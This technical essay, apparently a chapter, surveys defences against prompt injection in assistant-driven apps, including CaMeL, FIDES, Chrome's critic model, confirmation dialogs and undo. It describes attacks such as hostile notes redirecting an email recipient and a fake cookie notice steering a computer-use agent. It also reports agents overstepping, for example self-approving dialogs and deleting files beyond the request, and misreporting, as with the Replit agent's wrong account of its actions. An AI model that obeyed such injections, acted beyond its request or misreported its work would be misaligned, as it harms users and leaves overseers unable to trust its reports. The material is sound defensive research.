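Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, credits researchers at Google DeepMind with finding a gap in this design. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's email address is in some meeting notes. The planner correctly decides to look up the address and send the document. But a malicious instruction in the notes can make the reader, which extracts the address, return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then sends the document to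 the attacker, even though the plan hasn't changed.

### CaMeL: the request as a program

Google DeepMind's design, CaMeL (2025), closes this gap by tracking each value. The planner turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. For a request to email Anna, whose address is in a shared note, the program might be:

```python
notes = get_notes(list="Office move")
address = ask_reader("Find Anna's email address", notes)
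send_email(recipient=address, body="The list is up to date.")
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program one step at a time and records where each value came from. The notes are untrusted, so the address taken from them is also untrusted. Before `send_email` runs, a policy checks whether the recipient's address is one the user already trusts. If it is, the email goes out. Otherwise the interpreter can refuse or ask the user.

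Willison also points out a benefit that would suit phones, which is that the planner can run in the cloud because it receives only the request, while a smaller reader model processes the private notes on the user's device.

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts. CaMeL's designers wrote that it "effectively solves" the benchmark. Later tests support this for security but not for usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, tested an adapted version of CaMeL and found that none of 629 attacks succeeded. But this version completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack. SecureClaw's own defence completed 59 but let some attacks through.

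Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, got a better result with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. CaMeL completed 49 of the 97 tasks. It blocked at least 17 others even though there was no attack, and 22 failed because the plan didn't do what the user wanted. A stronger planner would probably fix some of those 22, but not the blocked tasks unless it found plans that the policies allow.

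### What researchers have added since

CaMeL checks each call just before it runs, so it may stop a program after earlier steps have changed data. Nikolaou and colleagues' addition, CaMeLoT, checks the whole program before any of it runs. It can also enforce an order, such as requiring the task-list app to archive tasks before deleting them. It fully reproduced 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies for AgentDojo. Most of the rest depend on facts known only while the program runs, such as who can currently open a shared file.

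According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), Python makes such advance checks harder because a variable's type can change as the program runs. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) uses a language whose type system rejects forbidden data flows before the code runs, and it doesn't need separate planning and reading models. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL and blocked every injection but one. In that case, the agent booked the right hotel, but its policy allowed it to quote reviews that mentioned the attacker's hotel.

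Labels can also disappear when one agent passes work to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) tested several agents that each used CaMeL separately, and a few attacks succeeded. In each successful attack, text from an untrusted source became part of the instruction that one agent gave the next, and the receiving agent treated that text as trusted. The researchers then sent data between agents through a separate channel that kept its labels, and no attacks succeeded.

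### FIDES: hiding only what is untrusted

The planner in Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built, works step by step instead of writing the whole plan in advance. It receives the results of its calls, except for any part with a stricter label than the conversation so far, which FIDES puts in a variable. In the task-list app, the planner could receive task numbers, dates and statuses, with a variable's name in place of each shared note.

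If the planner needs a note's contents, it can query a reader model or reveal the variable that holds them. Revealing the variable makes the rest of the conversation untrusted, and FIDES then blocks functions with serious effects.

Costa and colleagues also describe a compromise. Suppose a user asks the assistant to check three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The planner restricts the reader's answer to yes or no and inspects only that answer. If it is yes, the reader stores the meeting's details in a variable, and the planner passes the variable to the calendar function without inspecting its contents. The emails can influence whether the assistant creates an event, but they can't make it do anything else.

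The table shows results on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, after the researchers removed attacks that the benchmark had wrongly counted as successful. Each percentage is the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no label checks | 152 | 75% | 70% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 37% | 73% | 37.5% | 20% |
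| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 59% | 41% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The average across the four settings fell from 84% for the unprotected agent to 50% for FIDES. A better planner recovered some of this loss. With OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. When the researchers turned off the checks but kept the variables, 21 attacks succeeded, so hiding text wasn't enough by itself.

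The zeros depend on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a developer doesn't know in advance where attackers will write. In May 2026 Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. If a developer forgets to label a function, the framework treats data from that function as trusted and public, according to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). A hostile note would therefore count as trusted if the task-list developer forgot to label the function that reads shared notes.

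Confidentiality labels can also catch mistakes that involve no attacker. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to answer his email. Priya has sent him sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has asked about them. Once the agent has read both emails, only Alex is allowed to read anything it writes, so it needs his approval to reply to Marco.

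### Prototypes for phones and screens

Ahn and Lee built a version of this check into a modified copy of Android. The operating system tracks which apps' content an agent has read in the past 60 seconds. When the agent calls another app through AppFunctions, the system attaches a signed record of those apps. If the record includes an untrusted app, the receiving app refuses any call that would change something unless the user has confirmed the call.

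Two small models chose the attacker's recipient in all 19 recorded attacks, and the check stopped every message. It also stopped all 20 legitimate messages that the researchers tried to send after the agent had read the same untrusted content. In another test, it blocked a harmless task because the agent had read outside content for the previous task. Creating and checking the signed records usually took well under a millisecond, so the main drawback was that the check blocked legitimate work.

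Ahn and Lee also tried showing the labels to the model instead of enforcing them in code. This stopped a blunt injection in all ten trials, but two reworded versions each succeeded in all ten. When they tested one of those versions with the labels enforced in code, the model still followed the injection every time, but no message went to the attacker's recipient.

Agents that operate a screen are harder to protect because they normally look at the display before each step. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner wrote a program in advance to cover everything the agent might find on a desktop computer. These programs averaged about 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches for the AgentDojo benchmark. Of 109 tasks that an unprotected Claude agent had completed, the protected version completed 31 on the first attempt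 and 62 within five attempts.

The protected agent used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected one. A version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because it sent the planner the full history again at every step.

Foerster and colleagues could still mislead the CaMeL-based agent without adding a step to its program. They put a fake cookie notice in an advertisement. The agent's program already included a step for dismissing such notices, so it clicked the fake one and landed on an attacker-controlled site. A policy can require a trusted recipient for `send_email`, but it can't check a click in the same way because a click has no fixed meaning.

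### Chrome's site limits and its reviewing model

Google's Chrome browser has an agent that uses websites for the user. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a limit on which *origins*, roughly websites, the agent may use for each task. The agent may only read some origins, but may also act on others. If a user wants to buy the ingredients for a recipe, the agent might be allowed to read the recipe site, and to read, click and type on the shop's site. If an advertisement on the page comes from an unrelated origin, the model doesn't see it. The first version of this limit in Chrome tracked only the sites on which the agent could act.

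A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, reviews each action the agent proposes. It receives a description of the action but not the raw web page, and approves or rejects the action based on whether it serves the user's goal. Berschadski (2026) writes in *Future Mode Part 2* that if an attack hijacks the agent, the critic "vetoes the action instantly". Neither Parker nor Berschadski reports how often the critic misses a bad action or rejects a good one.

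Chrome combines fixed rules with a model's judgement. Ordinary code can reliably stop the agent from clicking on a site that isn't on the list. But when the agent tries to visit a new site, a variant of the critic, which can be wrong, decides whether the site is relevant. To prevent leaks through links, another fixed check blocks the agent from opening a web address that the model wrote unless it is a known public address.

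Google's *Android’s Agentic Future* describes Android's upcoming defences against prompt injection as similar to Chrome's, and says Gemini can use only the apps the user allows. Such a limit would keep a hostile note in the task-list app from affecting a banking app the user hasn't allowed. It wouldn't protect the other tasks, which are in the same app as the note. A reviewing model might detect that deleting 36 tasks doesn't answer a question about which took longest, but it could still misjudge a vague request.

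### The rule in the task-list app

The task-list app already needs to know who wrote each shared note, so it can label the notes without a model's help. With a separate planner and reader, the rule gives these results:

| User's request | What chooses the action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Clear the finished tasks" | The request | Deletes the 36 finished tasks |
| "Which finished tasks took longest?" | The request, though a note calls for a deletion | Answers the question and deletes nothing |
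| "Summarise the shared notes, then clear the finished tasks" | The request | Shows the summary and deletes the 36 tasks |
| "Delete the tasks that Anna's note lists as cancelled" | The request, while the note supplies the task numbers | Deletes only tasks that Anna could delete herself |
| "Do the first thing on my list", when a colleague wrote the first task | The colleague's task | Refuses or asks the user |

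The fourth result needs an extra policy, because if Anna's note could supply any task number, she could use it to delete the user's private tasks. If the policy allows only the numbers of tasks on lists that Anna may edit, the note gives her no new power.

The app also has to store labels in its database. Suppose the assistant saves a summary of the shared notes as a new task. Without a stored label, the summary would later look like the user's own writing, and the app would trust any hostile instruction in it. Text that the user pastes into a request can also be mistaken for the user's own writing.

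### Objections and the designers' replies

Users sometimes legitimately ask an assistant to follow instructions in a document. Costa and colleagues found that many of AgentDojo's banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and FIDES blocked most of these tasks, as it was designed to. In 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks, the right steps depended on data the agent had to read first.

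To recover some blocked tasks, the researchers propose letting untrusted text influence only a choice from a short list. The reader might answer only "schedule a meeting", "forward the email" or "send an out-of-office reply", and the planner would act on that choice. This works only if every option is acceptable whenever an attacker picks it. Even a yes-or-no answer is unsafe if "yes" empties the task list. The researchers left this feature out of the version they tested on AgentDojo, so their results don't show how many blocked tasks it would recover.

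Another objection is that labels spread until nearly everything is untrusted. Microsoft acknowledges that once the main model reads an untrusted item, the rest of the run is normally untrusted too. It suggests labelling individual fields instead of whole results, extracting only short answers from untrusted text, and telling the planner about the labels so it can avoid reading unnecessary data. In one Slack task, FIDES failed because the planner fetched a list of channels although the user had already named the right one. The planner might have avoided this if it had known the labels. But these measures give developers more labels and policies to write and maintain, a burden the CaMeL paper lists among that system's limitations.

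A wrong value can also do harm when the user chose the action. Costa and colleagues point out that a hostile email can still make the reader produce an empty summary. They suggest requiring trusted values where such errors matter, but that would block a lot of ordinary work. Ahn and Lee examined 81 sensitive values, such as recipients and amounts, in AgentDojo's correct solutions and found that 44 appeared only in the data, not in the user's request. A developer could require trusted values for deletions and payments while accepting untrusted text in a summary.

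Labels also don't correct a planner's own mistakes. In one banking test, the user asked the agent to change a password if any transaction looked suspicious. The agent saw a large amount and changed the password without reading what the payment was for. FIDES allowed this because everything the planner had read was trusted. For the same reason, the rule would not stop a planner that misreads "clear out the old stuff."

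## User confirmation and undo

Execution gates and provenance labels can't resolve an ambiguous request such as "clear out the old stuff", so the app has to ask before it acts or let the user undo the action afterwards. It has to ask before sending a message, because the user can't take back a message that someone has read. For a deletion inside the app, undo is often the better protection, because people approve most of what an agent asks them to approve.

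### Which actions should wait

Android Developers says apps should get the user's explicit approval before a model deletes data, makes a purchase, sends a message or changes a critical setting. Apple recommends considering what harm each of the assistant's functions could do. In its sample app for tea drinkers, one function can spend the user's money, another can leak data in a public post, and a third deletes photos, which is riskier if the app has no undo.

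A function can also be riskier than its name suggests. The sample app sets brewing timers, which can have labels. Hostile text could get the model to write an instruction in a label, and that instruction would enter the prompt again when the user later asked for a list of timers.

Asking the user to confirm every call to `delete_tasks` would also be a mistake. A user who has just said "clear the finished tasks" learns nothing from a dialog asking whether to delete 36 finished tasks, and gets used to pressing "OK".

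### The app has to write the question

Suppose the model writes a call and also a short description of it for the dialog. If a hostile note has influenced the call, it can influence the description too. Even an honest description may be too vague to help:

| What the call would delete | The model's question | The app's question |
|---|---|---|
| The 36 finished tasks | Clean up your tasks? | Delete 36 finished tasks? |
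| All 240 tasks | Clean up your tasks? | Delete 240 tasks, 204 of them unfinished? |
| 35 finished tasks, and 118 instead of 181 | Clean up your tasks? | Delete 36 tasks, 1 of them unfinished? |

The app writes the confirmation question from the parsed call and the database rows. It should use each task's status as it was when the request began, so that the assistant can't make the question more reassuring by first marking tasks as finished.

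Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an auto mode in which a second model approves or blocks actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this reviewer doesn't see the agent's own messages, because the agent could talk it into a bad decision. A person reading a confirmation dialog can be persuaded in the same way.

Users asked to approve a raw command can't always tell what it will do to their files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and in 31 of them the approval request gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a script looks routine but doesn't show the script's contents, which determine what happens to the files.

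The confirmation dialog can list some of the tasks, but a colleague could give a shared task a title that reads like part of the question. The app should show titles as plain text, clearly separated from its own wording. Once the user approves, the app should delete exactly the tasks it counted, without letting the model rewrite the call.

The answer to a confirmation dialog also has to come from the user. A phone agent may accept the dialog on the user's behalf, as agents did in Qian and colleagues' tests. For a very large deletion, the app could ask for a fingerprint, which an agent that only taps the screen can't supply. Spoken answers are also risky. TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* describes a flaw found in 2026, since fixed by Google, that could lead Gemini to take a spoken "yes" as approval of something the user had not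 understood.

### Google's rules for Gemini

Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* describes the controls on screen automation, a beta feature in which Gemini taps through other apps. Users can allow it every time, have it ask each time, or turn it off. Gemini may present a plan for approval before it starts. It then works on a virtual screen, and the user can watch live, stop the task, or take over at any point.

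Gemini may hand control back to the user for passwords, payment details, sign-ins, new accounts and the last step of a transaction. Google says Gemini "aims to ask" for confirmation before it sends a message or changes something like a delivery address. Google's examples of when Gemini hands back control or asks for confirmation don't include deleting data.

Google has also announced a setting to turn on the automation for individual apps, and a history of which assistants used which apps in the past 24 hours. While Gemini is working, the top of the screen shows a notification that the user can't dismiss.

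Google warns on its help page that these safeguards "don't guarantee protection against all risks". It says Gemini might make mistakes such as buying something without permission, and that the user is responsible for the result. Google calls monitoring the most important protection, but this advice fits poorly with a feature that works in the background so the user can do something else.

For now, few apps support Gemini task automation. Siddiqui (2026), in *Google's hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation*, found 114 apps on the list in the stable release of Android 17 and 20 more in a test version. Apps that aren't on the list can't run automated tasks, which probably excludes a small developer's task-list app.

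### Apple's rules for Siri

Apple's system decides whether to ask for confirmation based partly on the type of action. When a developer matches an action to one of Apple's schemas, the action inherits the schema's risk information. The schema for deleting photos, for instance, marks the action as destructive. Before Siri runs an action, the system assesses the risk from this information and the current situation, and prompts the user to confirm if the risk is high. If the user declines, the app's code never runs.

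Developers can't be sure when Siri will ask the user to confirm an action. In Apple's forum answer *Structuring Multi-Step Confirmations and Disambiguation in Siri Voice UX*, an engineer writes only that Siri "may automatically confirm" actions such as deletions. Siri may also skip confirmation for private tasks, which make up most of the list.

The app itself can ask the user to confirm an action. Apple's documentation tells developers to call *requestConfirmation()* before any work that might be destructive or unsafe. The method throws an error if the user cancels, so the deletion code that follows doesn't run. Developers can make the call conditional, so that the app clears 36 finished tasks without asking but requires confirmation before deleting 240.

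Apps that use Apple's model directly have a similar hook, `onToolCall`, which runs before every tool call and can stop it. Apple's sample code asks the user before ordering tea and lets every other tool run without asking. A developer who copies this code and later adds a deletion tool has to remember to add a confirmation prompt for it. Asking by default and listing the tools that may run without confirmation would be safer.

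An action can also require an unlocked phone. Developers can make a schema's unlock requirement stricter but not weaker. Requiring an unlocked phone stops a thief from deleting tasks through Siri on the lock screen, but it doesn't protect against malicious instructions in a note, because the owner has usually already unlocked the phone.

### How people respond to repeated requests

The largest measurements of user confirmation come from programmers. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), up from 93% in an earlier Anthropic post. The approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they do object when given a proposal they can readily understand.

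Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one confirmation request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the request appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked the command in 937 cases, or 89%.

The testers were working in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic was also arguing for a change to its product. Even so, the gap is very large. The testers caught only six commands that auto mode missed, and adding those would have raised the total from 937 to 943.

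Willison accepts that constant approval requests don't keep people safe, but notes that auto mode still let 11% through. Anthropic had earlier reported a 17% miss rate on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had asked for. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewing model detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. Under Anthropic's rule, "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them. A request to "clear out the old stuff" in the task list raises the same difficulty.

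*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports less bleak results from 113 people outside the software industry, who supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the user's request, such as reading bank transactions or permanently deleting an old timesheet. One group reviewed every action, another reviewed only those a model had flagged, and a third set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

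| How the group decided | Average requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Unrequested actions approved when asked | Timesheet deletion approved when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 18.0 | 60% | 40% | 35% |
| Actions flagged by a model | 10.0 | 54% | 46% | 36% |
| Rules set in advance | 10.9 | 40% | 67% | 59% |

The rules gave the weakest protection, mainly because people set 114 of 140 to "ask" and then approved most of the requests. People in this group saw a request only if their own rule was "ask", so their approval rates aren't fully comparable with those of the other groups. Yan also compared whole designs, so the results don't show which feature made people more willing to approve.

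People in all three groups distinguished between actions. In the group asked to approve every action, 88% accepted an unrequested call to the airport, but only 21% accepted a public post about the user's travels. Each request described the action in plain language and gave the data, recipient or amount involved. This may partly explain why people did better than Anthropic's testers, though the tasks were too different to compare directly.

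Some users turn off confirmation requests after being asked repeatedly. In 80 of the 290 reports of file damage, the user had let the agent act without asking. A task-list app would do better to ask for confirmation a few times a month, about changes that matter, than several times a day.

### Making deletions reversible

*GoEX* (2024) proposed letting people review what a model has done instead of approving each step, provided they can undo it. For email, for instance, it suggests saving a local copy of a message before deleting it. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed.

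In the task-list app, the simplest form is *soft deletion*. The app marks a task as deleted and hides it, but keeps the row:

```sql
UPDATE tasks SET deleted_at = ?, change_id = ?
WHERE id = ? AND status = 'finished' AND deleted_at IS NULL;
```

All 36 tasks get the same change number, so one tap on "Undo" can restore them together. Their subtasks stay linked because SQLite hasn't removed any rows and no cascading delete runs. Ordinary code can erase the tasks after 30 days.

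The assistant must not have a function that empties the bin of deleted tasks, or a hostile note could lead it to delete tasks and then erase them. The app also has to keep deleted tasks out of the assistant's searches, or the assistant might reveal something the user thought was gone. A user who wants a task erased immediately can do it by hand with a separate button.

Soft deletion doesn't help with five wrong due dates. For those, the app has to save the old and new value of each row in the same transaction as the change. It can then reverse the change with a condition:

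```sql
UPDATE tasks SET due = :old WHERE id = :id AND due IS :new;
```

If the user has since corrected a date by hand, the condition fails and the correction stays. Waghmare and Sufi tested this method on SQLite in *Can You Undo It?* (2026). It restored the right row even when other rows had changed in the meantime, and left a row alone if someone had edited it again. By contrast, restoring a saved copy of a whole text file erased later work in all eight tests that included any. The tests were small and had one writer at a time, so they don't cover two people saving at once.

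The app also has to check that it has saved the old values before it changes anything. If saving fails, it should treat the change as irreversible and ask the user to confirm it.

### A trial run before a large change

For a larger deletion, the app can get the numbers for its dialog by trying the change and cancelling it:

1. Open a transaction and record the tasks on the list: 240, of which 204 are unfinished.
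2. Run the statement and look again. Nothing is left.
3. Roll the transaction back, which restores all 240 tasks.
4. Ask the user: "Delete 240 tasks, 204 of them unfinished?"
5. If the user agrees, run the statement in a new transaction, and commit only if it affects the same tasks as before.

The app shouldn't leave the first transaction open while the dialog is on the screen. SQLite allows one writer at a time, so a user who took five minutes to answer would hold up every other change.

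A trial run is safe only if the function does nothing outside the database. If the function also emails the people on a shared list, the trial run will send those emails.

### Delayed synchronisation and a protected log

Undo on one phone is less useful once the server has sent the deletion to other users. The app can wait, say, ten minutes before sending a large deletion to the server, and cancel it if the user taps "Undo". *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a more general system called Cordon, which works on a separate copy of the data and holds outgoing effects until its checks pass.

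During the ten-minute delay, a colleague may work on a task that the user has deleted. The delay also doesn't help a user who notices the loss that afternoon. The server therefore needs soft deletion too, so that a later undo can go out as a new change that restores the tasks on every device.

Rolling back the whole app can cause new damage if it also removes the record of messages and payments the app has already sent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites demonstrations in which restored agents paid twice. The app should keep that record where an undo doesn't change it.

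The execution gate can write that record as part of a log. Each entry needs the time, the user's request, the parsed call, the affected tasks with their old values, and whether the user approved. The log should be in a separate file or on the server, and the model should have no function or SQL connection that can change it. An assistant's own account can't replace the log because it can be wrong, as the Replit agent's was.

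After each change, the app can use the log to show a message such as "5 due dates changed. Undo". This matters most for small alterations, which are easy to miss. The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) wanted to know whether they could undo an action and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened.

### What undo can't reverse

Waghmare and Sufi give three conditions for full restoration. Someone must have saved the earlier state, the user must be able to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. A soft-deleted private task meets all three. A leaked note fails the last one, because the attacker still knows its contents after the database is restored.

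An app can hold a message for 30 seconds so that the user can cancel it, but once the message is sent, it cannot be undone. *Parallax* (2026) proposes saving the earlier state before every destructive action, but still calls for human approval before irreversible actions that affect outside systems.

Undo only partly reverses deletions on a shared list. The user can restore the 60 shared tasks, but a colleague may already have noticed a task was missing and cancelled a meeting because of it.

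### When to run, ask or refuse

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes, from no effect to irreversible. They suggest letting an agent make restorable changes and then notify the user, but requiring approval before any irreversible action. The classes don't account for how much harm an action does, so an app also needs to limit how much a single request can change. The table uses a limit of 50 tasks per request as an example.

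| Effect of the instruction | Up to 50 tasks | More than 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Shows tasks to the user as plain text | Run | Run |
| Makes a change on the phone that the app can fully undo | Run, then show the result with "Undo" | Do a trial run, ask with exact numbers, and keep "Undo" |
| Changes tasks on a shared list | Run, delay synchronisation and show "Undo" | Ask, then delay synchronisation |
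| Makes a change that the app can only partly undo | Ask, and list the tasks | Ask, and list the tasks |
| Sends tasks to someone else | Ask, and show the recipient and the exact content | Refuse, and let the user do it by hand |
| Erases tasks permanently | Refuse, and let the user do it by hand | Refuse, and let the user do it by hand |

If a hostile note causes the assistant to delete the 36 finished tasks while the user is only asking a question, the app moves them to the bin and shows a message, and the user can restore them. If the assistant tries to delete all 240 tasks, the app asks the user to confirm and gives the number of unfinished tasks, 204. A developer might also set the limit to zero for unfinished tasks, since users rarely want to delete those in bulk.

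Classifying actions doesn't by itself reduce the number of confirmation requests. Waghmare and Sufi applied their policy to recordings of 1,209 harmless agent runs, and it would have triggered 1,904 requests, against 1,895 for a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes. The classes also depend on judgement. One of the two researchers reviewed the draft labels with AI help and agreed with them for only 75 of 148 tools. To request confirmation less often without adding risk, the developer has to make more of the app's actions reversible.
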